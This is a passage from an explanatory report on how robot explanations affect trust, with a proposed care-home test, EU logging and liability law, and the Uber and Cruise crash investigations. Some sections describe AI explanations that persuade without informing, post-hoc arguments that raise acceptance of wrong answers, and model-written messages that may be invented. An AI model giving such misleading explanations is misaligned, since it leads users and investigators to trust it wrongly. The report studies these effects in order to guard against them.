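Persuasive explanations add 12 good outcomes simply because they make people follow the robot more often and the robot is usually right. Only informative explanations make people better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones. Someone who followed every recommendation would get 80 good outcomes, almost as many as with informative explanations, but would also follow all 20 errors. When a robot is mostly reliable, counting good outcomes therefore favours anything that makes people follow it.

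If overriding a right recommendation does 1 unit of harm and following a wrong one does *c* units, the total harm is 14*c* + 24 without explanations, 18*c* + 8 with persuasive ones and 6*c* + 12 with informative ones. Persuasive explanations therefore do more harm than none when *c* is greater than 4. In a care home, *c* could easily be far above 4, because overriding a right recommendation may mean a five-minute walk for a nurse, while following a wrong one may leave a resident without her heart medicine.

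### A scouting robot that is sometimes wrong

The best-known experiments on this question used a simulated scouting robot. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), the robot scanned each building in a town and declared it safe or dangerous. People then chose whether to put on protective gear before searching the building. Using the gear took extra time, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal, and the team had to start again.

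One robot was always right. Another had a faulty camera and sometimes missed armed gunmen. Some versions gave only a verdict, while others added a confidence level, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment", or reported what the chemical sensor, camera and microphone had detected. The analysis covered 140 people recruited online, each of whom did three missions with one version. These are the results for the faulty robot:

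| Message | Trust (1 to 7) | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Successful missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Verdict and confidence | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Verdict and sensor readings | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |

Explanations made no significant difference when the robot was always right. When the robot was faulty, explanations greatly improved people's decisions. People also followed the faulty robot more often when it explained itself, but this increase was not significant.

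When the robots gave their confidence levels, people trusted the faulty robot about as much as the perfect one (6.15 and 6.18). They still made good decisions, because the faulty robot's confidence dropped when its sensors disagreed, which warned them about its errors. Without the data on decisions, the similar trust ratings would be alarming. Wang, Pynadath and Hill suggest that people may have trusted the robot more because its explanations made it more useful.

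A companion paper, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), adds a version of the explanation that gave only the chemical sensor and camera readings. With the faulty robot, people who received this version made the correct decision 74.0% of the time and rated their trust at 4.28 on average, about the same as with no explanation. They might realise that the camera was unreliable, but they couldn't tell whether there were gunmen inside. The microphone reading helped because it could pick up a suspicious conversation when the camera showed nothing. An explanation has to help people decide what to do, and extra detail about the robot doesn't always help with that.

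In a follow-up, *Is It My Looks?* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2018), 61 students at a US military school each worked with eight versions of a robot that judged 12 of every 15 buildings correctly.

| Measure | Verdict only | Verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| How well people felt they understood it (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Correctly named the faulty parts | 41% | 28% |
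| Recommendations followed | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |

In this study, people who heard the robot's confidence levels said they trusted it more but followed it less often, and following it less was the right choice. They also felt they understood the robot better but knew less about what was wrong with it. The researchers suggest this is because people without explanations had to work out the fault for themselves. Knowing less about the fault matters little to a nurse who only needs to know whether to carry a dose, but a technician who relied on confidence levels might never find the broken camera.

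The researchers treat it as a sign of calibration that people followed 78.9% of recommendations from a robot that was right 80% of the time. That comparison proves little, because someone who followed 80% of recommendations at random would make only 68% correct decisions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). The 85.1% is much better evidence. It also makes it possible to estimate *r* and *w* from the averages:

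followed = 0.8*r* + 0.2*w*

correct = 0.8*r* + 0.2(1 − *w*)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives correct − followed = 0.2(1 − 2*w*). Without explanations, the difference is 0.69 − 0.893 = −0.203, so *w* is about 1. With confidence levels, it is 0.851 − 0.789 = 0.062, so *w* is about 0.35, while *r* rises only from about 0.87 to 0.90. People therefore followed practically all the robot's errors without explanations but only about a third of them when shown confidence levels, and most of the improvement came from the errors they caught.

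These results depend on the robot being more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. If it is just as confident when it is wrong, its confidence levels can persuade people but can't help them judge when to trust it. A maker can check this in the robot's logs before testing anyone. For example, about 80% of the assessments that the robot gave with about 80% confidence should have been right.

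### Why good results make a robot seem kind

Gurney and colleagues found another weakness of questionnaires when they reanalysed data from the 2016 experiments and a later one. The robot's readings and recommendations followed a fixed script, so people working with the same version had different results only because they made different choices. Those who chose better rated the robot as more benevolent, even after the analysis controlled for its version and how often they had followed its recommendations. Ten more correct choices were associated with a rating about one point higher on the seven-point scale.

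This is a correlation. People who had done well probably felt good about the whole experience and gave the robot some of the credit, as a nurse might when filling in a form after a calm shift. People who liked the robot may also have paid more attention to it. But in Edmonds and colleagues' bottle-opening experiment, a written summary improved people's predictions without raising their trust.

### Reasons that persuade without informing

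People sometimes trust robots far too much even when the robots give no explanation. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a real robot guide people in a building, then set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot during the emergency, although half of them had just seen it guide them badly. In a 2024 talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, still reported that people tend to overtrust robots. The talk confirms the earlier finding but comes from the same line of research.

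The same kind of situation can produce the opposite behaviour on a screen. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) used a simulated evacuation similar to the one in which Robinette, Howard and Wagner had tested apologies. The robot first took people on a roundabout route. This time, when the alarm went off, a crowd ran towards one exit while the robot pointed to another. The researchers tested each of four messages on about 60 people and took the figure for no message from an earlier experiment.

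| The robot's message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Would you like to follow me? | 22% |
| ... because I am a robot? | 25% |
| ... because I am an emergency robot? | 32% |
| ... because I know the closest exit? | 44% |

People have no reason to follow a robot just because it is a robot. The increase from 12% to 25% was not statistically significant, so this experiment doesn't prove that such empty reasons work, and Nayyar and colleagues leave that question to future work. More worryingly, the most persuasive message suggested an advantage that didn't exist, because both exits were equally far away. A much longer message persuaded no more people than a short one, and it delayed people by about seven and a half seconds.

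The contrast between 12% and 100% shows how much the setting matters, but it doesn't measure how much more people trust real robots than simulated ones, because only the simulation had a crowd running the other way. Nayyar and colleagues warn that simulated and real evacuations can differ greatly, so a test on a screen may seriously underestimate overtrust.

In other experiments, explanations raised trust, but the experiments didn't show whether that trust was deserved. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019), 89 people read conversations with a shopping robot that could afford only one of two things its owner wanted. When asked why it hadn't left with both, the robot explained that it would have had to take something it hadn't bought, which was worse than leaving something behind. People agreed more strongly that they trusted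 the robot to obey norms when it gave this explanation than when it recited its rules in clumsy, half-translated logic. Trust was also higher than when the robot answered vaguely that the alternative "would have broken more important rules", but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.060).

The paper concludes that the prediction about trust was confirmed, but this evidence supports it less strongly than that. The robot also always obeyed its rules, so more trust was appropriate. The study did not test how people would respond to an equally well-phrased justification from a robot that had stolen the watch.

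In *Explain yourself!* (Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues, 2022), 92 people watched videos of two simulated robots playing a complicated form of noughts and crosses, and bet on the winner. Both robots used the same learned strategy, but in two of the three groups one of them explained its moves. People in those groups placed 90 of their 183 bets on the explaining robot, which was appropriate because the robots were equally good. They did not rate it as more competent or intelligent, but they found it more lively and human-like, which could later lead them to overestimate what it can do.

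The most recent result comes from Xin Ye and Lionel Robert, who found that people trusted rule-enforcing robots more when the robots explained themselves clearly and enforced the rules consistently, as the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robots are enforcing rules. How they treat people matters* (2026) reports. Consistent enforcement is a good reason to trust a robot because it concerns what the robot does, but a clear explanation is a good reason only if it also helps people recognise unfair decisions. If a security robot wrongly turns a visitor away, its explanation should help her see that she has grounds to object, rather than make her leave quietly. A test of such a robot should therefore include wrongful refusals and count how many people contest them.

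### Arguments for and against

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), a study of language models, measured responses to right and wrong answers separately, which most robot studies do not do. In the study, 125 people with a high-school education judged an AI's answers to mathematics and science problems from an Indian entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. The problems were difficult enough that few people could check the answers themselves.

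| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| An argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

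Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and post-hoc arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures support this only for post-hoc arguments, since people who saw the full reasoning accepted no more wrong answers than those who saw no explanation. People who saw arguments for and against accepted wrong answers least often, but their judgments were no more accurate overall than those of people who saw the full reasoning (60.4% in both groups). With 25 people in each group, the differences in how often people accepted wrong answers amount to a handful of answers out of about a hundred, so they could easily be due to chance.

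People's opinions of the explanations were again unreliable. In 83% of cases, they found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written it after the AI had answered. They found the AI's own reasoning helpful for this in only 56.5% of cases.

The exact percentages don't carry over to robots. A nurse sees within minutes whether the medicine arrived, and she works with the same robot every day, so she can learn when to doubt it. A hospital would also soon stop using a robot that was wrong half the time. But a nurse who can't see the corridor has to rely on the robot's report, much as someone who can't check a calculation has to rely on the machine's answer. Giving evidence on both sides also applies to robots. "My scanner registered something in the east corridor, but my camera did not" gives her a reason to look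 for herself. The three-sensor reports in the scouting experiments worked in much the same way, since the microphone and camera readings could conflict.

### Explaining after a failure

An explanation can repair trust after a robot fails, but this only helps if the robot deserves to be trusted again. In the 2018 scouting experiment, some versions of the robot admitted each error and promised to update their algorithms after the mission. This had no significant overall effect on trust or decisions. It may have slightly raised trust in robots that gave no other explanation, from 2.86 to 3.13, but it made no difference to trust in those that gave confidence levels. People worked with each robot for only one mission, so they never saw whether it kept its promise.

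A later experiment, which Gurney and colleagues summarise, used a robot that learned during a single mission of 45 locations. After an error, one version reported what it had changed and whether it would now give the same advice for the same readings. People followed this version more often and made more correct decisions than when the robot explained only its recommendations or explained nothing. Reporting a real change therefore seems to help more than making a promise, particularly if the robot also tells people when the error could happen again.

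A well-timed apology can get people to follow a robot again, but according to Wagner's slides *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, empty messages and messages shown too briefly for people to consider do not. Getting people to follow the robot again is the wrong goal if its fault is still there.

An explanation works as an excuse when it makes past errors seem acceptable without helping anyone spot the next one. Wang, Pynadath and Hill use the word "excuse" for a 2003 experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people who learned beforehand why an automated aid might make mistakes trusted it more, even though it was unreliable. In the care home, "Sorry, glare on the floor confused my scanner" would be an excuse. If the robot instead said "When the sun is on the floor of the east corridor, I may report obstacles that aren't there", the nurse would know when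 to check.

The effect of an explanation also depends on the kind of failure. *I know this looks bad, but I can explain* (Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 156 people in which explanations increased trust in an AI teammate that had disobeyed orders but reduced it when the AI had lied. Disobedience can have a good reason, such as a danger that the person giving the order didn't know about. When the AI has lied, lower trust is probably the correct result.

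Friendly behaviour is no substitute for an explanation. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 people talked and made decisions with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact with some people, and stayed still with others. Sometimes it interrupted them or pressed illogical suggestions on them. These errors reduced trust and the robot's influence whether it was expressive or still.

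The difference appeared in people's levels of oxytocin, a hormone known for its role in social bonding, which rose when an expressive robot made errors. People with higher levels trusted the robot less and took its advice less often. The researchers interpret this as suspicion. They say that people grow especially wary of expressive robots, but their results show that errors damaged trust and influence with or without gestures. The article describes no test of explanations after the errors, so it remains unclear whether a good reason would have helped. It makes sense for robot makers to work on preventing and explaining errors before adding gestures such as nods. People are also right to become wary of a robot that gives illogical advice.

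### A test for the care-home robot

The test needs a decision in which staff can follow the robot or override it. Before each delivery, the robot tells a nurse whether it will bring the dose on time. She follows it by leaving the dose to the robot if it says it will be on time, or by carrying the dose herself if it says it will be late. The packets in the test are empty, and staff deliver the real medicine by hand.

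Twenty-four nurses and care assistants take part, including night and agency staff but nobody who helped to specify the robot. A small home can share the test with other homes or require the maker to run it. Each person does three sessions on different days. In each session, they go through 20 recorded deliveries on a phone while sorting packets, because staff on a medicine round don't give messages their full attention. After each decision, they learn whether the delivery was on time.

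**Messages.** Each session uses a different kind of message:

- the forecast alone: "I will bring the dose on time."
- the forecast with an empty reason: "I will bring the dose on time because I have planned my route."
- the forecast with the robot's real explanation: "I will bring the dose on time. The east corridor is blocked, but the dining room was clear ten minutes ago."

The message with an empty reason shows how much of the effect comes from persuasion alone. Four people complete the sessions in each of the six possible orders, so practice doesn't favour any kind of message.

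In each session, the forecast is right for 15 deliveries and deliberately wrong for five. All five errors predict that the robot will be on time when it will be late, since the opposite error leads only to a needless walk. The errors should come from the robot's logs or from a simulator. For example, a crowd may have gathered in the dining room since the robot last checked it. The robot's own software has to generate the explanations, because explanations written by a person may contain clues that the real robot would never give. The tester should also check beforehand that the stated reasons are the real causes.

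Participants know that the robot makes mistakes, but not how many. Five errors in 20 is far more than a robot in daily use should make, so staff will be more alert and will probably catch more errors than on an ordinary morning.

Each kind of message yields 360 decisions about right forecasts and 120 about wrong ones. At the end of each session, staff estimate how many of the 20 forecasts were right, which is easier to check against the actual number than a trust rating. The home sets the limits before anyone sees the results.

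| Measure | The real explanation fails if |
|---|---|
| Wrong forecasts followed | Staff follow more than 36 of 120 (30%) |
| Comparison with the empty reason | The share of wrong forecasts followed is less than 20 points lower |
| Right forecasts followed | Staff follow fewer than 306 of 360 (85%) |
| Estimated number of right forecasts | The average is below 12 or above 18, when the true number is 15 |

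Missing any one of these limits means failing the test. The third limit is necessary because a nurse who carried every dose herself would never follow a wrong promise, but the home would get no use from the robot. The figures of 30% and 85% come from the example of the 100 recommendations, and a home whose residents take more urgent medicines should allow fewer errors. If staff follow exactly 36 of the 120 errors, or 30%, the true rate could be anywhere between about 23% and 39%. The range could be even wider because each person contributes five decisions. A result close to the limit is therefore a reason to repeat the test with more people.

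A phone test may miss overtrust that appears only when people work with the real robot, so each person then handles four deliveries with it. In one delivery, a helper blocks the dining room after the robot last checked it. The explanation fails if more than seven of the 24 people leave that dose to the robot, even if the explanation did well in the phone test. The next day, with both routes clear, each person handles one more delivery. If more than six still carry the dose themselves, the robot's explanation of the failure has not restored warranted trust.

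Residents don't decide who carries the medicine, but they can overtrust the robot in a more dangerous way, by expecting it to fetch help if they fall. To check for this, a carer asks each resident after a month what they would do if they fell while the robot was in the room. Anyone who says the robot would fetch help has not taken in the warning that it doesn't notice falls. One such answer is enough for staff to explain the warning to that resident again, and for the home to check whether the robot's voice or manner is misleading people.

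The home should repeat the phone test, with new errors, whenever an update changes what the robot detects, how it decides or what it tells people. An update that makes the robot more reliable can also make its remaining errors harder to spot.

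## Keeping the records that investigators and courts need

Suppose that on the morning of the late delivery, the resident gets up to look for the robot, falls and breaks her hip. The nurse remembers a message from the robot about a trolley. That message is weak evidence of what the robot did, because it leaves out nearly everything the robot did and the software that produced it may be at fault. If a language model wrote the message, part of it may be invented. Unless the robot saved it, investigators must also rely on the nurse's memory of what it said.

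The message is good evidence of what the nurse had been told, and a false message could itself have contributed to an accident. It therefore belongs in the decision log, the time-stamped record of what a robot sensed, decided and did. The log also needs the following:

| The log records | On the medicine round | Without it, an investigator can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor inputs | Distances measured by the scanner | Whether the robot misread the corridor or planned badly |
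| Commands | The nurse's order and the commands to the motors | Whether a person or the software started a movement |
| Software version | Versions of the planner, the map and the person detector | Whether an overnight update changed the robot's behaviour |
| Options considered | Waiting, the corridor, the dining room | Whether the robot had a better choice |
| Chosen action | The dining room | Whether the wheels did what the planner had chosen |
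| Reason | The check that failed | Which of several possible causes the software acted on |
| Clock time | The time of each entry | Whether the warning came before the fall |

If a robot's clock is wrong, investigators can mistake the order of events. Suppose the clock runs 40 seconds slow, so a warning sent at 8:07:10 appears in the log as 8:06:30. A resident who fell and pressed her call bell at 8:06:50 then seems to have fallen after the warning, when she fell before it. The robot should therefore synchronise its clock with the building's other systems and record any difference.

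### The ethical black box

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. They called it an ethical black box because they consider it irresponsible to use social robots without one. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft open standard. The box records sensor data, motor commands, the actual positions of moving parts and the robot's decisions, ideally with the reasons for them. Data flow only from the robot to the box, so the box can't affect how the robot behaves.

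The one-way rule conflicts with one of the uses they propose, as they acknowledge, because a robot that answers "Why did you just do that?" from its black box has to read from it. A maker can avoid this by writing each record twice, once to the sealed box and once to a working copy that the "why?" button uses.

When the box is full, it overwrites the oldest records. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), flight recorders typically hold 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's recorder may hold as little as 30 seconds. A box that holds a million records and writes ten a second covers just under 28 hours. If a doctor finds two days after a fall that a hip that seemed only bruised is broken, that box has already overwritten its records of the fall. Staff therefore need a simple way to copy the log after any incident, even one that seems minor.

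The draft standard requires less than its name suggests. Each operational record must contain the time and a checksum, a short code that reveals accidental damage to the data. But the fields for sensor readings, motor commands, camera pictures, sound and the robot's version number are optional, as is the field for "robot decision code and reason". A box could therefore follow the draft and still be of little use to an investigator, so buyers have to specify the fields they want. One way to do so is to use IEEE 7001's higher levels for investigators.

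Researchers have tried the box in staged accidents. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one trial, in which volunteers acted out an accident with a wearable robot that supports the upper body. Other volunteers played the investigators, who interviewed the injured person and the witnesses, then considered the testimony alongside the data from the box. They had to establish what had happened, why, and what changes would prevent another accident.

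The trial is part of a series that develops and tests both the recorder and the investigation process. It shows how people can use the two kinds of evidence together, but it wasn't designed to measure how much more often investigators reach the right answer with a log than without one.

### One year, five years and "exclusively"

The European Union's Machinery Regulation makes some of these records compulsory from 20 January 2027. Under Section 1.2.1 of Annex III, all machines within the Regulation's scope must be able to keep a log of interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after sale, for five years after each upload. The same section requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to record data on the decision-making of their software-based safety systems as well, and the maker must ensure that these data are kept for one year.

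The second duty requires far less than a full decision log. It applies to software with a safety function, such as a person detector that stops the wheels. A planner that chooses between a corridor and a dining room normally has no such function. The text also doesn't require a reason in words or a record of the options the software rejected.

Both kinds of record exist "exclusively" to show a competent national authority, on its reasoned request, that the machine meets Annex III. The section therefore gives no right to see the data to an injured resident, her family, her lawyer or the care home. It also does not require anyone to tell them that the data exist, or to keep the data longer because someone has been hurt.

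It is less clear whether the word "exclusively" also prevents a court from using the data. A manufacturer could argue that it does, but the better reading is probably that it limits the purposes for which the Machinery Regulation itself requires the records, and doesn't take away powers that courts have under other laws. Otherwise, a person injured in an accident couldn't use the most relevant evidence about it. No court has been able to decide this because the duty to keep the records doesn't yet apply.

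Section 1.1.9 is more useful to an injured person because it has no such restriction. It requires a machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to provide this information at all times in an easily accessible form. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention, legitimate or not, in its software or settings.

### How product liability law rewards good logs

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, gives injured people a way to obtain evidence. It covers software as well as physical products and makes manufacturers pay for injuries that defective products cause, even if nobody was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the particular needs of the product's intended users, which matters for a robot that works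 among frail people.

The new directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, the day by which member states must have their laws ready. The original text covered only products placed on the market after that day, but a correction in May 2026 changed the wording to "after 8 December 2026". Older products stay under the previous directive.

Many countries were late in preparing. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) surveyed all 27 member states with less than four months to go:

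| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| New law complete | 3 (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) |
| Draft law ready | 12 |
| Early steps only | 7 |
| No known public progress | 5 (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) |

Germany has since moved from the second group to the first. Its parliament scheduled the vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that month (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). The delays matter because a directive doesn't by itself create duties between private parties. If a country misses the deadline, a resident who sues a manufacturer has to rely on the old national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

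Under Article 9, a claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim for compensation plausible. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence that it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable way, which for a robot maker comes close to a duty to explain the robot's log. Reed Smith notes that the defendant may have to compile or classify material instead of just handing over files.

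Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but relieves it in several situations:

- If the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- It presumes the same if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to protect against the kind of damage that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.
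- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions. In recital 46, the European Union applies the presumption about safety rules to products that lack the legally required means to log information about their operation. Under recital 48, a claimant doesn't have to explain the inner workings of an AI system to show that proof is too difficult.

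Suppose a robot and a resident collide at a corner and she falls. With a complete log, the manufacturer may be able to show that the robot detected her, braked within a tenth of a second and was standing still when she walked into it. If the manufacturer left out a compulsory log, it faces a presumption that the robot was defective and has little evidence to rebut it. A log of software versions also helps, because a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, unless the cause was software or an update within its control.

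Makers have less reason to keep records where no law requires them. A good log can also prove that the robot was at fault, and a court can only order a defendant to disclose evidence the defendant has. A maker might therefore decide to record as little as possible. The rule on excessive difficulty reduces the benefit of doing so but doesn't remove it, because the claimant still has to show that a defect was likely.

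The time limits don't match either. An injured person has three years to sue, counted from when she knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right normally expires ten years after the product came onto the market. But after one year, the maker may delete the safety data that the Machinery Regulation requires. If a resident's family first suspects the robot after 14 months, the maker may have lawfully deleted the data and can say it has nothing to disclose.

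The Directive also does little to help a claim against the care home, which is not a manufacturer unless it substantially modifies the robot. A claim that the home was careless falls under national law. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts order users of high-risk AI to disclose evidence too, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, the MEP Brando Benifei talks to Jahangir (2026) about the resulting gaps, including how hard it is to assign responsibility among the many companies behind one system. In October, EU lawmakers were still split over whether to revive such rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

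### What the AI Act and vehicle law add

Article 12 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and to monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. These requirements will apply to machinery only through delegated acts due by August 2028, and those acts need not require organisations that use the system to keep the logs they control. A care home that stores a robot's logs on its own server may therefore have no duty under these rules to keep them.

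Vehicle law is older and more specific. New cars in the EU must have an event data recorder, which saves data such as speed and braking from just before a collision until just after it. The data are anonymous and go to national authorities for accident research. Automated vehicles need a second recorder that shows whether the system or the driver was in control. German law on automated driving also gives injured people access to some of the data.

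| Rule | What it records | Kept for | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, safety decisions | Data on decisions by safety software that evolves | 1 year | National authority, on reasoned request |
| Machinery Regulation, software | Interventions and versions of safety software | 5 years | National authority, on reasoned request |
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Events relevant to risks and monitoring | At least 6 months | Provider, and authorities on reasoned request |
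| German law on automated driving | Time and place of each change of control between driver and system | 6 months, or 3 years after an accident | Authorities, and third parties who need it for a claim |

The German rule would be a good model for robots. It requires data to be kept longer after an accident, and it requires the vehicle's keeper to pass the data on to people who need them to make or defend a claim. But the data show only who was in control, not why the system acted as it did. An investigation into a death in Arizona shows how much more a detailed log can reveal.

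### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The car was driving itself, with a safety operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's recorded data to reconstruct what the software had registered. The radar and the lidar, a laser scanner, both detected her in good time:

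| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and moving along the next lane |
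| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path, so the car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, too late to steer round, and the software holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the car starts to slow down |
| 0.02 | | The operator takes the wheel |

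Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore kept treating a woman who was steadily crossing the road as an object that had just appeared. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

They had also added a one-second delay before emergency braking so that the car would not brake for false alarms. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when the delay began and hit her at 39 mph. By a rough calculation, braking hard at 7 metres per second squared from the start of the delay would have cut the impact speed to about 20 mph.

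No single explanation from the car would have revealed this fault. If the operator had asked 2.5 seconds before the impact why the car wasn't braking, "There is a bicycle in the next lane" would have been a faithful answer. Investigators could find the fault only by reading the sequence of classifications alongside the design documents that explain what the software did each time a classification changed. A log of only the final decision would have shown a car that registered a bicycle too late.

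Uber also used the recorded sensor data to test a remedy. It ran the data through later software and reported that the new version would have recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the impact and started braking soon afterwards. This evidence is useful, but it comes from the company that was under investigation. To check it, an outside investigator would need both the data and a working copy of the software.

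Records also helped establish what the human operator had been doing. She told investigators that she had been watching the self-driving system's display. Video from inside the car showed her looking down repeatedly during the drive, and data from a streaming service showed that a television programme had been playing on her phone.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including weak supervision of operators and failure to address people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention when a machine usually works. But prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

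### San Francisco, 2023

The records were also good in the Cruise case, but the company didn't report everything they showed. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph.

The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to examine the data, found that the taxi's software had wrongly registered a side collision. The taxi was supposed to move out of traffic after that kind of collision. The log therefore accurately recorded why the software moved the taxi, but investigators could discover that the software was wrong about the collision only by comparing the log with the video.

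Cruise knew about the dragging by the next morning. Its staff played video of the accident in meetings with regulators but didn't mention the dragging, and connection problems disrupted the playback. Its first written reports to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, also left it out. A law firm that Cruise hired found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings. The firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, and said that the evidence it reviewed did not establish an intention to mislead.

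Cruise faced consequences for its reports as well as for the accident. California suspended its driverless permits later that month, partly because the company had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over its incomplete reports. Two months later, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

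An explanation to a regulator can thus omit the main cause of harm, just as a robot's message to a nurse can. Better logging inside the car wouldn't have prevented that omission, but a rule requiring the company to give the regulator the complete recording along with its summary would have helped. The same applies to courts under the new Product Liability Directive. A judge who asks a manufacturer for an understandable presentation of its log should also ask for the raw log, so that an independent expert can check what the presentation omits.

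### Who holds the log, and who could change it

After an accident, the maker of a robot often holds the only complete log, because the robot sends its data to the maker's servers. The EU's Data Act gives the owner of a connected product a right to readily available data from its use. But the right doesn't cover information that complex software has derived from those data, and a maker might argue that this includes the robot's recorded reasons for its decisions. The care home should settle access in the purchase contract, including the right to download the log without the maker's help. The home also needs software that can read the log if the maker goes out of business.

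Whoever holds the log may have a motive to change it. The draft standard for the ethical black box uses a checksum that isn't cryptographic. It reveals a damaged memory chip, but a person who edits a record can simply calculate a new checksum. A hash chain is harder to defeat. It uses a cryptographic function H, which turns any text into a short code in such a way that nobody can feasibly find another text with the same code. The code for each record also depends on the code before it:

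code 500 = H(code 499, record 500).

Altering record 500 changes code 500 and every later code. Someone could recalculate all of these codes to hide the change, so the robot should send its latest code every hour to somebody independent, such as the home's insurer. The altered chain won't match the codes that the insurer holds. The method can't reveal changes to records written since the last code was sent, or show whether a record was true when the robot wrote it.

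Records can also intrude on bystanders' privacy. The draft black box can store pictures and sound, which would help an investigator but could also capture residents in their bedrooms and visitors who never agreed to be recorded. The home's contract requires distances and outlines instead. This protects people's privacy but makes the evidence somewhat weaker, since an outline may not show whether an obstacle was a trolley or a person bending down.

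As a compromise, the robot could keep 30 seconds of encrypted video, overwrite it continuously, and save it only after hard braking, a collision or a press of an emergency button. These triggers would miss some incidents, such as a resident falling in her room while the robot is in another corridor. The GDPR allows the home to refuse a request to erase footage that it needs for a legal claim.

### When the log contains no reason

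*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that a record of a robot's internal states would let an investigator discover exactly why it made a wrong decision. That is plausible for the kind of robot the paper describes, which has a separate ethical component that reasons in steps. It isn't true of a vision-language-action model, because an investigator can't read a reason from the numbers that make up its internal states.

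The log should preserve the exact sensor inputs, the instruction, the model version and any random numbers the model used, so that an investigator can rerun the decision and apply the removal test. The maker must also keep a working copy of every version of the model, including each day's version if the robot keeps learning after delivery. The log should include any reasoning the model generated before the robot moved, labelled as model output and not as the established cause of the decision.

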